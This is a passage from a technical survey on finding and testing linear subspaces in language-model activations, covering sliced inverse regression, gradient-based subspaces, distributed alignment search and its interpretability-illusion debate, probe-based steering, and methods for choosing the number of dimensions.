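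The order of averaging and squaring matters too. The Jacobian lens, introduced by Anthropic researchers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), averages the Jacobian itself over token positions and a thousand prompts to find directions that make the model more likely to say a given word in most contexts. In the worked example, the average gradient is 2 along $x_1$ and zero along $x_3$ and $x_4$, whose slopes cancel. For Gaussian activations, the average gradient equals the least-squares weights by Stein's lemma, so an averaged Jacobian misses much the same directions as a linear probe.

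Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that real activations are far from Gaussian, so the match with least squares is doubtful. They still find that averaging suppresses directions whose effect differs between contexts. That suits the lens's purpose but makes it unsuitable for finding every direction that matters. They also prove that the directions it selects can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the activations' variance.

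### Saturated outputs and rare inputs

Gradients vanish where the output no longer responds. If P is the probability of "yes" in a choice between two answers and z is their logit difference, then

$$\nabla P = P(1-P)\,\nabla z$$

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.001 when P is 0.999. The AGOP squares this factor, so a prompt with P = 0.999 gets about 63,000 times less weight than a prompt with P = 0.5 and the same gradient of z. Shafran and Geva found a similar effect when they tried to raise the probability of words related to a concept. Their interventions were about 95% less effective where the corresponding factor was low.

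Using the logit difference as the outcome removes this factor, but parts of the network can still be inactive. Suppose f contains the term $10\max(0, x_9 - 4)$. The slope along $x_9$ is 10 for about 3 activations in 100,000 and zero for all others, so the AGOP entry for $x_9$ is only 0.003. About 73% of samples of 10,000 activations would contain no such case and would give an estimate of exactly zero. To study rare inputs, such as the few prompts that trigger a harmful behaviour, one has to include them in the sample deliberately.

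### Other token positions

The last token's activation $X$ doesn't fully determine the output $Y$ across prompts, because later layers also use activations from earlier positions. A gradient taken with the prompt fixed can therefore point in a different direction from the one a regression across prompts would find. Suppose $Y = x_1 + c$, where $c$ comes from an earlier token and always equals $x_8$. The gradient points along $x_1$, but the best predictor of $Y$ from $X$ is $x_1 + x_8$, so the central subspace is the line midway between the $x_1$ and $x_8$ axes, 45 degrees from the gradient.

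One solution is to study each prompt as a separate function. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) fixed all tokens but the last and replaced the layers with a 32-dimensional linear model. They used it to predict how strongly adding a concept's direction at each layer would shift the final score for that concept. The predicted and measured rankings of layers had a mean rank correlation of 0.995 in GPT-2-large and about 0.77 in the smallest GPT-2. These tests covered pushes along a single chosen direction, so they don't establish that 32 dimensions capture the model's response to every change.

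X can instead be the activations at all positions. For a 20-token prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, X contains 81,920 numbers, which together determine the output.

### Outcomes without a gradient

The network doesn't compute outside labels, such as whether a statement is true, so they have no gradient to use. Marks and Tegmark's difference log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) does have a gradient, but the difference describes the model's answer, which may be wrong. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) builds subspaces from the gradients of predicted probabilities, so it requires a differentiable output. For networks without one, it adds a readout and treats the choice of readout as part of the definition of what it measures.

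Some outcomes based on the model's own output have no useful gradient either. Whether the top token is "No" changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Generating a response has the same problem because each token is a discrete choice. One can instead differentiate the log-probability of a fixed response, but that is a different outcome from whether the model would have written it.

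### Approximate subspaces

Even for a suitable outcome, the AGOP of a real network may have no zero eigenvalues. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) makes this point about the output step, where the sensitivity matrix can have full rank and the directions differ mainly in how sensitive the prediction is to them. If an AGOP has full rank, the central subspace is the whole activation space, and any smaller subspace is an approximation that depends on the chosen eigenvalue cutoff.

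*Shaped SAEs* (2026) splits the directions of an averaged Jacobian in Gemma-2-2B into "live" and "quiet" ones. It tries four cut-offs, which keep between 768 and 1,792 of the model's 2,304 dimensions.

A much smaller subspace can be enough for a narrower outcome. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked four models to label behaviour as taboo, normal or expected by choosing the letter A, B or C. They computed the gradients of the logit differences between letters at the last position before the answer and scaled each gradient to length 1. They then kept the smallest number of leading directions (2, 4, 8 or 16) that captured at least 90% of the squared gradients on separate prompts.

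They then took a steering vector, the average difference between activations for two of the labels, and split it into a part inside this subspace and a part outside it. The inside part had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of its effect on the choice of letter, while the outside part produced 1.0%.

The subspace was a good approximation for the outcome Gao and colleagues had differentiated, the choice of letter. When they reassigned the letters to different labels, the steering vector mostly still pushed the model towards the old letter instead of the new letter for the same label. A subspace built from letter gradients can therefore account for nearly all of a measured effect without containing the model's judgement of what is taboo.

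## Subspaces that predict a behaviour and subspaces that drive it

A subspace is sufficient if nothing else in the activations a model actually produces helps to predict Y. A direction drives a behaviour if intervening to push activations along it changes the behaviour. A direction can help to predict a behaviour without driving it, and the reverse is also possible.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a very small example. Their network takes a number x, copies it into two of its three hidden units, and outputs a weighted sum of all three:

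$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output is always x.

| Unit | Value on every input | Predicts y | Changes y when pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | x | yes | no |
| $h_2$ | 0 | no | yes |
| $h_3$ | x | yes | yes |

A unit like $h_1$ is causally disconnected, and one like $h_2$ is dormant. The $x_8$ direction in the earlier example $Y = x_1 + c$ was also disconnected. It predicted $Y$ because it always equalled $c$, which came from another token, but changing $x_8$ had no effect on $Y$.

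Sufficiency can't separate $h_1$ from $h_3$, since either unit alone determines y. The gradient, which is (0, 2, 1) for every input, does separate them, but its largest entry belongs to $h_2$, which never varies. Multiplying the gradient by $\Sigma^{1/2}$, as the error bound for active subspaces requires, gives a multiple of (1, 0, 1). This removes $h_2$ but gives $h_1$, whose gradient entry is zero, the same weight as $h_3$.

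### Correlated concepts

A direction can belong to a predictive subspace because it correlates with the behaviour, even if the model doesn't use it to produce that behaviour. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one coordinate of an activation encodes whether the next verb is singular or plural, and the other encodes which verb it is. Suppose the model writes "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" the other 30%. The verb coordinate then predicts number perfectly and carries all 0.88 bits of information about it. Removing all information about number from these activations would therefore require deleting both coordinates.

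Partly correlated features are less of a problem for sufficient subspaces than for a difference of means. The central subspace excludes a feature that is merely correlated with the relevant one, unless the activation contains only a noisy copy of the relevant feature.

Guerner and colleagues remove the correlation by building hybrid activations. They split each activation into a part $X_\parallel$ inside a candidate concept subspace and a part $X_\perp$ perpendicular to it. They then combine $X_\parallel$ from one text with $X_\perp$ from another, chosen independently, and let the model predict the next word from the result. In the example, 21% of the hybrids call for "walks" and 21% for "go", and the verb coordinate no longer gives any information about number.

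Let C be the concept value of the predicted word W, and let $I_q$ be mutual information measured on the hybrids. A perfect concept subspace then has four properties:

- **Erasure:** $I_q(C; X_\perp) = 0$, so the rest of the activation says nothing about the concept.
- **Encapsulation:** $I_q(C; X_\parallel) = I_q(C; X)$, so the subspace contains everything about the concept.
- **Containment:** $I_q(W; X_\parallel \mid C) = 0$, so the subspace says nothing else about the next word.
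- **Stability:** $I_q(W; X_\perp \mid C) = I_q(W; X \mid C)$, so the rest of the activation keeps all other information about the next word.

Guerner and colleagues state that the information in the two parts adds up to the total, in which case erasure would imply encapsulation. Label C, the sign of $x_3x_4$, is a counterexample. Removing $x_3$ erases the label perfectly, but $x_3$ alone carries no information about it, so both properties need to be checked.

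Guerner and colleagues tested single directions found by LEACE, a linear erasure method. In GPT-2 Large, removing the direction for verb number eliminated 78% of the information about verb number, but the direction alone contained only 52%. The figures for Llama 2 were 76% and 55%. In both models, removing the direction left almost all other information about the next word intact. Across all concepts, including French grammatical gender and opinions in restaurant reviews, the averages were 64% and 50%. They couldn't tell whether the shortfall came from correlated features that misled LEACE or from nonlinear encoding. Changing the direction's value controlled whether the generated verb was singular or plural in both models, but the same procedure failed for French gender.

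### Distributed alignment search

LEACE derives its direction from labels, and the hybrids test that direction afterwards. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses interventions to find the subspace.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, applied it to short texts that refer to a technician as "they", then to a customer as "she", and end with a sentence about the technician that has a gap for the pronoun. One hypothesis is that the model stores the technician's pronoun and copies it into the gap. DAS tests it as follows:

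1. Choose pairs of texts, a base and a source, and work out what the hypothesis predicts if the stored pronoun moves from the source to the base. If the base has "they" for the technician and the source has "she", the model should now answer "she".
2. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k. Start with a d × k matrix V whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1.
3. Run the model on both texts and record the activations $x_b$ and $x_s$.
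4. Replace the base's projection onto the subspace with the source's:

$$\tilde x = x_b + VV^\top(x_s - x_b)$$

5. Finish the base run from $\tilde x$. Adjust V by gradient descent to make the predicted answer more likely, and leave the model's weights unchanged.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 over many pairs, then test V on new ones. The swap accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

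Trinley and colleagues used a variant that also learns k. They tested two further hypotheses: that the model repeats the most recent pronoun, and that it follows the stereotype for the occupation. In six models, DAS found a subspace for every hypothesis, with swap accuracies between 0.60 and 1.00 at the best layers. They then froze each subspace and tested it on data designed for the other hypotheses. The subspace for the most recent pronoun behaved differently from the other two, which scored alike on most datasets and appear to be largely the same subspace. Finding a subspace for each hypothesis therefore doesn't establish that the model has a separate mechanism for each.

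If swapping a subspace always produces the source's output, whatever the base, then the subspace is sufficient. Two sources with the same projection give the same hybrid when combined with the same base, so their outputs must be equal, which means the projection determines the output. The reverse doesn't hold, because $h_1$ in the three-unit network is sufficient for y but swapping it does nothing.

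### A direction that passes the test although the model does not use it

Even a perfect swap test doesn't show that the model normally uses the subspace. In the three-unit network, consider the direction

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1, 0)$$

which is half disconnected and half dormant. Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5, with hidden values (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along v adds 2 to each of the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the source's output, although $h_3$, the unit that normally carries the signal, hasn't changed. Swapping $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1.

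For any output that is linear in the activation, with gradient g, a swap along a unit vector v changes the output by

$$(g^\top v)\,\big(v^\top (x_s - x_b)\big)$$

The first factor measures how strongly v drives the output, and the second measures how much the activation along v differs between the two inputs. The two factors can come from different parts of v, and here the difference comes from $h_1$ and the effect from $h_2$. Infinitely many unit vectors satisfy $(2v_2 + v_3)(v_1 + v_3) = 1$, and all of them pass the test perfectly.

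Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The prompt mentions Mary and John, then names John again as the person giving away some milk, and stops before the recipient's name. The model correctly continues with "Mary". According to earlier work, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. This block has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden layer cannot affect its output.

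They ran DAS on the block's hidden units and on the activation after layer 8. The table shows what share of the logit difference between the two names each swap removed on average. A share above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Feed-forward block | Activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| everything | −8% | 124% |
| the DAS direction | 47% | 141% |
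| the DAS direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the feed-forward block, one direction had a large effect even though swapping the entire block slightly helped the model give the right answer. Removing the part of that direction that is disconnected from everything downstream eliminated most of the effect. The activation after layer 8 has no such disconnected directions, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that the name-picking heads can't read, which made little difference. The DAS direction there also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient of those heads' attention.

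The misleading direction also worked on new names, objects and sentence templates, so it was not due to overfitting. Makelov and colleagues also found such directions with DAS when they searched for 100-dimensional subspaces, and when they studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They expect such directions in most feed-forward blocks between two components that communicate. They recommend running DAS on the activations between layers, which carry everything that earlier layers pass on at that token.

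### The reply and later safeguards

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include DAS's inventors, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that $h_3$, the unit that carries the signal, would also fail the removal test. The only connected direction in the three-unit network is the gradient's, (0, 2, 1), and the projection of $h_3$ onto it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, they calculate that swapping only this projection gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

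This figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues swap the whole projection onto the line it spans, which is equivalent to rescaling the vector to length 1. The hidden values then become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so nothing is lost. Contrary to a footnote in the reply, rescaling doesn't increase the loss here. But the misleading direction also passes the test with rescaling, because its connected part lies along the same line. The removal test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

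The reply's more general point, that a faithful representation may well have a disconnected part, still holds because activations can vary along disconnected directions. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the three hidden units exchanges the roles of the misleading and faithful directions. Calling one of these directions real therefore assumes that the network's own units are the right way to describe it.

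Wu and colleagues also object that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with swap accuracies of around 85% in their own work. They would take a figure that low to mean that the method had found nothing. Makelov and colleagues argue that one component among several can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own, and that three components with this effect would together change it reliably.

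The best evidence for the illusion comes from a different experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction therefore can't be evidence of something the block has learned.

Later studies add more controls. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used prompts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." A DAS subspace of at most four dimensions controlled which colour the model gave. They counted only its improvement over random subspaces and simpler swaps. In three model families, a subspace trained on one kind of context, such as a character's beliefs, also controlled the model's answers in other kinds, such as fiction and the past.

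Such transfer makes overfitting unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a dormant direction, because a dormant direction could work in every context that shares the same signal. Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction also transferred to new sentences.

### Nonlinear maps make the test empty

DAS looks for a linear subspace. One could instead transform the activation with an arbitrary invertible function, swap some of the transformed coordinates, and transform the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any network can be matched to any algorithm in this way, so every hypothesis passes the swap test perfectly.

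The main condition is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough function can then work out the input from the activation, compute the hypothesized variable, and return an activation that leads to the predicted output. The function itself then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. In experiments, swap accuracy was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, and the learned functions also worked on new data.

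The same problem arose earlier for prediction, where almost any single direction was sufficient for a finite set of activations if the predictor could be arbitrarily complicated. The general proof doesn't apply when DAS is restricted to linear subspaces, but Makelov and colleagues' example shows that the results can still be misleading. For features that may not be linear, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* suggests weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

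### How many dimensions correctness needs

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined prediction, erasure, steering and DAS in one study of correctness. They used 11 models from five families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each paired with correct and incorrect answers. They gave the models these answers and read the activation at the last token. Linear probes distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97.

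They then used partial least squares, which picks directions that covary strongly with the label, and trained a linear probe on the first k directions. Every model did best with 2 to 8 dimensions. GPT-2's AUROC fell from 0.758 with three dimensions to 0.621 with 32, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell only from 0.951 with two to 0.939 with 32. In a separate test on Qwen2-7B, the best number of dimensions was 12 for TruthfulQA and between 2 and 5 for three other datasets.

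These numbers are not estimates of the structural dimension. For a yes/no label, the first k partial least squares directions span

$$\delta,\ \Sigma\delta,\ \dots,\ \Sigma^{k-1}\delta$$

where δ is the difference of means and Σ the covariance. More directions let the probe move from δ towards the discriminant direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, but they also make overfitting easier. The probe's output is a score along one direction for every k. Even if the classes were Gaussian with equal covariance, so that one direction was sufficient, accuracy could peak at five dimensions. Cho and colleagues' results for linear discriminant analysis fit this reading. It estimates $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ directly and needs only one direction, but with so few examples it did worse than even the first partial least squares direction.

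Cho and colleagues also report that nonlinear classifiers came within 0.02 AUROC of the linear probe in nine models, but in their detailed results a classifier based on convex hulls was up to 0.05 worse. None of the nonlinear classifiers they compared was clearly better than the linear probe. On Qwen2-7B, a classifier that gives each class its own covariance scored 0.921 and logistic regression scored 0.910, so differences in covariance may improve prediction slightly.

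However, all these classifiers used only the eight dimensions that partial least squares had selected. That method selects directions by their linear covariance with the label, so it would usually discard the directions of labels B, C and D before a nonlinear classifier could use them. The comparison shows that, within the eight dimensions, the classes differ mostly in their means. It doesn't test for nonlinear information elsewhere in the activation.

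Cho and colleagues next erased one direction in five models with RLACE, an adversarial method. The AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51, which is chance. Iterative nullspace projection left it at 0.58 to 0.75 even after 32 removals. They point out that RLACE's success with one direction doesn't show how many directions matter, because removing one is always enough to stop linear detection of a yes/no label. The experiment also measured detection, not the model's answers, so it doesn't show that the model needs the direction.

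Steering Qwen2-7B by adding the probe's direction to its activations lowered the error rate of its answers from 0.61 at the most negative setting to 0.52 at the most positive. Random and perpendicular directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. Across six models, the probe's direction changed it by between 2.8 and 10 points. The scoring was crude because it counted words that a response shared with the correct and incorrect reference answers.

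### Whether DAS bounds the number of dimensions

Cho and colleagues argue that only DAS puts an upper bound on how many dimensions the causal effect occupies. They ran it on five models with subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions, found the best results at 1 to 5, and concluded that at most five dimensions carry the effect.

They are right that steering and erasure set no such limit, but their DAS experiment doesn't set one for the models either. It trained the swap on stored activations to change a separate classifier's prediction. The language model never ran on the altered activations, so the experiment provides no evidence about what drives the model's output.

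The scores also hardly depend on k:

| Model | 1 dimension | Best | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.762 (5) | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.784 | 0.784 (1) | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 (3) | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 (3) | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 (3) | 0.894 |

The best number of dimensions is in brackets. A single dimension scores within 0.011 of the best in every model, a gap no larger than the typical variation between test sets in the paper's other experiments. The scores are AUROCs for classification, not rates of successful swaps.

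A swap test on the model could put an upper limit on the number of dimensions needed. If swapping five dimensions always gave the source's output, those five would be sufficient for the output on the tested inputs. We would still not know which directions the model uses, because a dormant direction could be among the five. Methods other than DAS can also find small subspaces with large effects on the output. Gao and colleagues' gradient subspaces of at most 16 dimensions accounted for nearly all of a steering vector's effect on the choice of letter.

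Cho and colleagues also found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA transferred poorly to three other datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. When they tested Qwen2-7B on multiple-choice questions, the detector scored 0.957 on answers that they supplied but only 0.688 on the model's own answers. A subspace that predicts whether a given answer is correct is therefore much worse at predicting whether the model is about to make a mistake.

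### Detection and steering compared

Steering with a probe's direction worked to some extent in Cho and colleagues' study. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested more broadly whether directions that detect a concept well also steer well. They used 500 concepts, with 144 training examples per concept, and two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2. A language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so one low rating pulls it down sharply.

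| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first three methods were about equally good at detection, but their steering scores differed more than fivefold. The sparse autoencoder was much worse at detection than the linear probe but steered better.

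Part of the explanation is probably that probe weights are meant to read activations, not to move them. In the earlier example with the correlated coordinates u and v, the right weights are (1, 0), but the class means differ along (1, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to an activation therefore produces combinations of u and v that are rare in the data. In general, the displacement that matches the weights w is Σw. For the discriminant weights, this is the difference of means.

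This can't explain why ReFT-r1 did better still. ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both tasks, training it to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write text containing the concept when the direction is added to its activations. A steering vector trained only for the second goal scored 0.026, the lowest of all the methods, although it detected concepts with an AUROC of 0.912.

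## Choosing the number of dimensions and the amount of data

SIR, SAVE and the gradient methods return a ranked list of directions, and the researcher has to decide how many to keep. Sampling error almost always gives irrelevant directions eigenvalues above zero, so the researcher can't simply keep every direction with a nonzero eigenvalue.

Label C is the sign of $x_3x_4$. Its two classes have the same mean, so SIR's true eigenvalue is zero. But in a sample of 10,000 activations, the class means differ slightly along each of the 4,096 coordinates, and these small differences add up. With two slices, SIR's only nonzero eigenvalue equals the share of the label's variance that a linear fit explains in the sample. For a label with no linear signal, this share averages about $d/n = 4{,}096/10{,}000 \approx 0.41$. The true eigenvalue for label A is 0.637, so 0.41 could easily be mistaken for a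 real finding.

### Testing the trailing eigenvalues

Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, worked out how large the trailing eigenvalues should be by chance. Suppose X is normal and SIR's true matrix has k nonzero eigenvalues. Let $\bar\lambda$ be the average of the d − k smallest sample eigenvalues. For large n,

$$n(d-k)\,\bar\lambda \;\sim\; \chi^2 \text{ with } (d-k)(H-k-1) \text{ degrees of freedom}$$

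where H is the number of slices. The average trailing eigenvalue should therefore be about (H − k − 1)/n. In Li's simulations with 10 coordinates, 400 samples, ten slices and two true directions, this gives 0.0175, and the observed averages were between 0.016 and 0.018.

The researcher first tests k = 0 dimensions. If the trailing eigenvalues are larger than expected by chance, the test rejects that k and the researcher tries k = 1, and so on. The estimate is the first k that the test does not reject.

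With little data, this procedure tends to choose too few dimensions. One of Li's examples was $Y = x_1(x_1 + x_2 + 1)$ plus noise with standard deviation 1. At the 5% level, the test would have missed the second direction in more than half of the 100 simulated datasets. With a different function and half as much noise, it found both directions every time. With a lot of data, the procedure sometimes chooses too many dimensions, because a 5% test still rejects the correct k about 5% of the time, however large the sample.

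Li's test estimates the rank of SIR's matrix, which can be smaller than the structural dimension. This rank is zero for label C and at most one for any yes/no label. Li and Wang derived a sequential test for directional regression, whose matrix can reveal more than one direction for a yes/no label.

According to *Model-based SIR for dimension reduction* (2015), the chi-squared formula also holds for non-normal X under the linearity and constant-variance conditions. *Asymptotic and bootstrap tests for subspace dimension* (2016) bases its test on the same average but makes the stronger assumption that the irrelevant part of X is independent of Y and the relevant part together. Gaussian activations with a shared random multiplier satisfy SIR's linearity condition but violate this assumption.

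### Permutation tests

Cook and Weisberg proposed a permutation test in 1991 that replaces the chi-squared formula with shuffled data, so it also works for SAVE. To test k dimensions, the test keeps each activation's scores on the first k directions together with its label, and shuffles the remaining coordinates among the activations so that any link between those coordinates and the label is accidental. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how large the trailing eigenvalues get by chance.

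For k = 0, this amounts to shuffling the labels, and the test is valid for any distribution of activations and any sample size. For larger k, the test requires the strong independence assumption above, because shuffling also breaks any dependence between the kept scores and the other coordinates. If the real data has such dependence, the shuffled datasets are a poor comparison.

*Minimum Average Deviance Estimation for Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2016) applies a permutation test to a method that fits Y directly, testing k dimensions against k + 1. Permutation tests also tend to stop early when the signal is weak. *On expectile-assisted inverse regression estimation for sufficient dimension reduction* (2019) compared permutation and formula-based tests on two simulated models. Both tests became more reliable as n grew, and the formula-based test did better on one of the models.

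### The ladle estimator

Luo and Li (2016), in *Combining eigenvalues and variation of eigenvectors for order determination*, use the stability of the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. If two eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors are arbitrary within a plane, so a slightly different sample gives quite different ones. All irrelevant directions have a true eigenvalue of zero, so the estimated subspace becomes unstable as soon as it includes one of them.

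To measure this, Luo and Li draw bootstrap samples, which are samples of size n taken from the data with replacement. Let $B_k$ contain the first k eigenvectors from the full data, and $B_k^*$ those from a bootstrap sample. The instability $f(k)$ is the average of $1 - |\det(B_k^\top B_k^*)|$ over the bootstrap samples, which is 0 if the subspaces always coincide and at most 1. The estimate is the k that minimises

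$$g(k) = \frac{f(k)}{1 + \sum_i f(i)} + \frac{\hat\lambda_{k+1}}{1 + \sum_i \hat\lambda_{i+1}}$$

The first term penalises choosing too many dimensions. The second penalises choosing too few, because it is large if the next direction still has a large eigenvalue. A plot of g often looks like a ladle, hence the name.

For label C with plenty of data, SAVE's eigenvalues are 0.405, 0.405 and then zeros. The second term is 0.224 at k = 0 and k = 1. At k = 1 the subspace is also unstable, because the estimated direction within the plane of $x_3$ and $x_4$ changes from one bootstrap sample to the next. Both terms are close to zero at k = 2, and the subspace is unstable again at k = 3. The ladle estimate is therefore two dimensions.

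In a simulation with 10 coordinates, 300 samples and two true directions, the ladle estimator with SIR found the correct number of directions in 91% of runs, while two sequential tests did so in 78% and 75%. With 40 coordinates and 600 samples, neither test found the correct number in any of 1,000 runs, because the sample eigenvalues no longer followed the distribution that the tests assume. Methods that used the eigenvectors remained accurate.

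Luo and Li prove that the ladle estimator finds the correct rank with probability approaching 1 as n grows, so it avoids the 5% error rate that a test keeps however large the sample. The proof holds d fixed and assumes that bootstrap samples vary around the data as the data vary around the truth. That assumption is doubtful when n is close to d. A bootstrap sample from 6,000 activations contains only about 3,800 distinct ones (63%), too few to whiten 4,096 coordinates.

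Weak directions can make the ladle estimator choose too few dimensions. For the label that follows the sign of $x_1$ three times in four and the sign of $x_3x_4$ otherwise, SAVE's eigenvalues are 0.128, 0.025 and 0.025. Stopping at k = 1 adds only 0.021 to g, so a little extra instability at k = 3 is enough to make the estimator miss two of the three directions.

Luo and Li also limit the search to d/log d dimensions when d exceeds 10, and *Fréchet Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Random Objects* (2020) adopts the same rule. For 4,096 coordinates, the limit is 492. *On order determination by predictor augmentation* replaces the bootstrap by adding random coordinates to X. A relevant direction should put no weight on these coordinates, so an eigenvector that puts weight on them is probably noise.

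### Cross-validated prediction

One can also choose the number of dimensions that predicts best on new data. Tan and colleagues split the data into several parts, estimate the subspace without one part, and predict each left-out Y as a weighted average of the other Ys. The weight of activation $x_i$ in the prediction for $x^*$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 \lVert \hat R(x^*) - \hat R(x_i)\rVert^2\big)$$

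where $\hat R(x)$ is the projection of x onto the k estimated directions. They choose the k with the lowest squared error.

This method requires no formula for the eigenvalues, but it depends on how well the predictor works. Because the predictor predicts the mean of Y, the method can't detect directions that affect only the spread of a numerical outcome. With few samples, it tends to choose too few dimensions, since a weak direction adds more estimation error than information. With many samples, it can easily choose too many, since an unnecessary direction barely worsens the predictions.

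The number of dimensions chosen also depends on the measure of success. For the label that mixes $x_1$ with $x_3x_4$, accuracy is 87.5% with $x_1$ alone and more coordinates can't raise it, so cross-validated accuracy can't show that the label depends on more than one dimension. The best possible squared error does fall, from 0.109 with $x_1$ to 0.094 with all three coordinates. But it stays at 0.109 with only $x_3$ added, because $x_3$ is useless without $x_4$. A search that stops at the first dimension that brings no improvement can therefore stop too soon.

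### Why the best number depends on the number of labels

A peak in probe accuracy at k dimensions reflects the number of labels as well as the structure of the activations. Suppose two equally common classes are Gaussian with identity covariance. Their means are 1 and −1 along the first coordinate, 0.1 and −0.1 along each of the next nine, and zero along the rest. The structural dimension is 1, because a single weighted sum of the ten coordinates carries all the information about the label. A difference-of-means probe that uses only the first k coordinates has roughly the following accuracy on new data:

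| Coordinates used | 50 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | 83% | 85% |
| 100 | 73% | 84% |

The best of these choices is one coordinate with 50 labels and ten with 1,000, although the activations are the same. The nine weak coordinates help only when there are enough labels to estimate their weights, and the structural dimension did not determine either peak. The peaks at 2 to 8 dimensions that Cho and colleagues found for correctness could have the same cause. Repeating such an experiment with several training-set sizes would show whether the peak moves.

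### How much data SIR needs

For label A, SIR gives the same direction as least squares, so we can calculate its typical error. With 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 activations, the estimated direction is about 32 degrees from $x_1$. With ten activations per coordinate (about 41,000 in total), the angle is 14 degrees, and with a hundred per coordinate it is about 4 degrees.

The error depends almost entirely on the ratio d/n. *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions* (Lin, Zhao and Liu, 2015) analyses the case in which d grows with n. Under technical conditions on X and the slices, SIR converges to the central subspace if and only if d/n approaches zero. The "if" part, which Li had already sketched in 1991, assumes that the structural dimension is fixed and the smallest relevant eigenvalue doesn't shrink towards zero. Lin and colleagues prove the "only if"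 part for Gaussian activations and a single relevant direction. In their simulations of a simple linear model, the average angle settled at a positive value when d and n grew in proportion.

If there are more coordinates than samples, Lin and colleagues keep only the coordinates whose slice means vary most and apply SIR to those. Like the sparse methods described earlier, this works only if few coordinates matter.

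*On the optimality of sliced inverse regression in high dimensions* (2017) treats the smallest nonzero eigenvalue λ of SIR's matrix as a signal-to-noise ratio. This eigenvalue tends to shrink as the structural dimension r rises, which helps explain why SIR often fails in practice to recover the whole central subspace when r exceeds 4, although in theory it should succeed for any fixed r.

Huang, Tian and Lin (2023), in *On the Structural Dimension of Sliced Inverse Regression*, studied smooth random functions of r Gaussian projections. They proved that, with high probability,

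$$\lambda \le C e^{-\theta r}$$

for positive constants C and θ. Intuitively, a typical function of many projections takes any given value in many different places, and their positions largely cancel when SIR averages them.

Huang and colleagues also proved that when λ is very small, no estimator can guarantee an error below the order of rd/(nλ) for every model with that signal strength. Together, the two results imply that the required sample size typically grows at least as fast as $e^{\theta r} r d$. This is a worst-case bound, so another method may need far less data for a particular function. They argue that the bound also applies to SAVE, but not to methods such as MAVE that target the central mean subspace.

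### The generative leap exponent

SIR fails on label C however much data it has, but SAVE succeeds, so a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on one method would be fairer. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) proposes such a measure for Gaussian activations whose label depends on a small, fixed number of projections.

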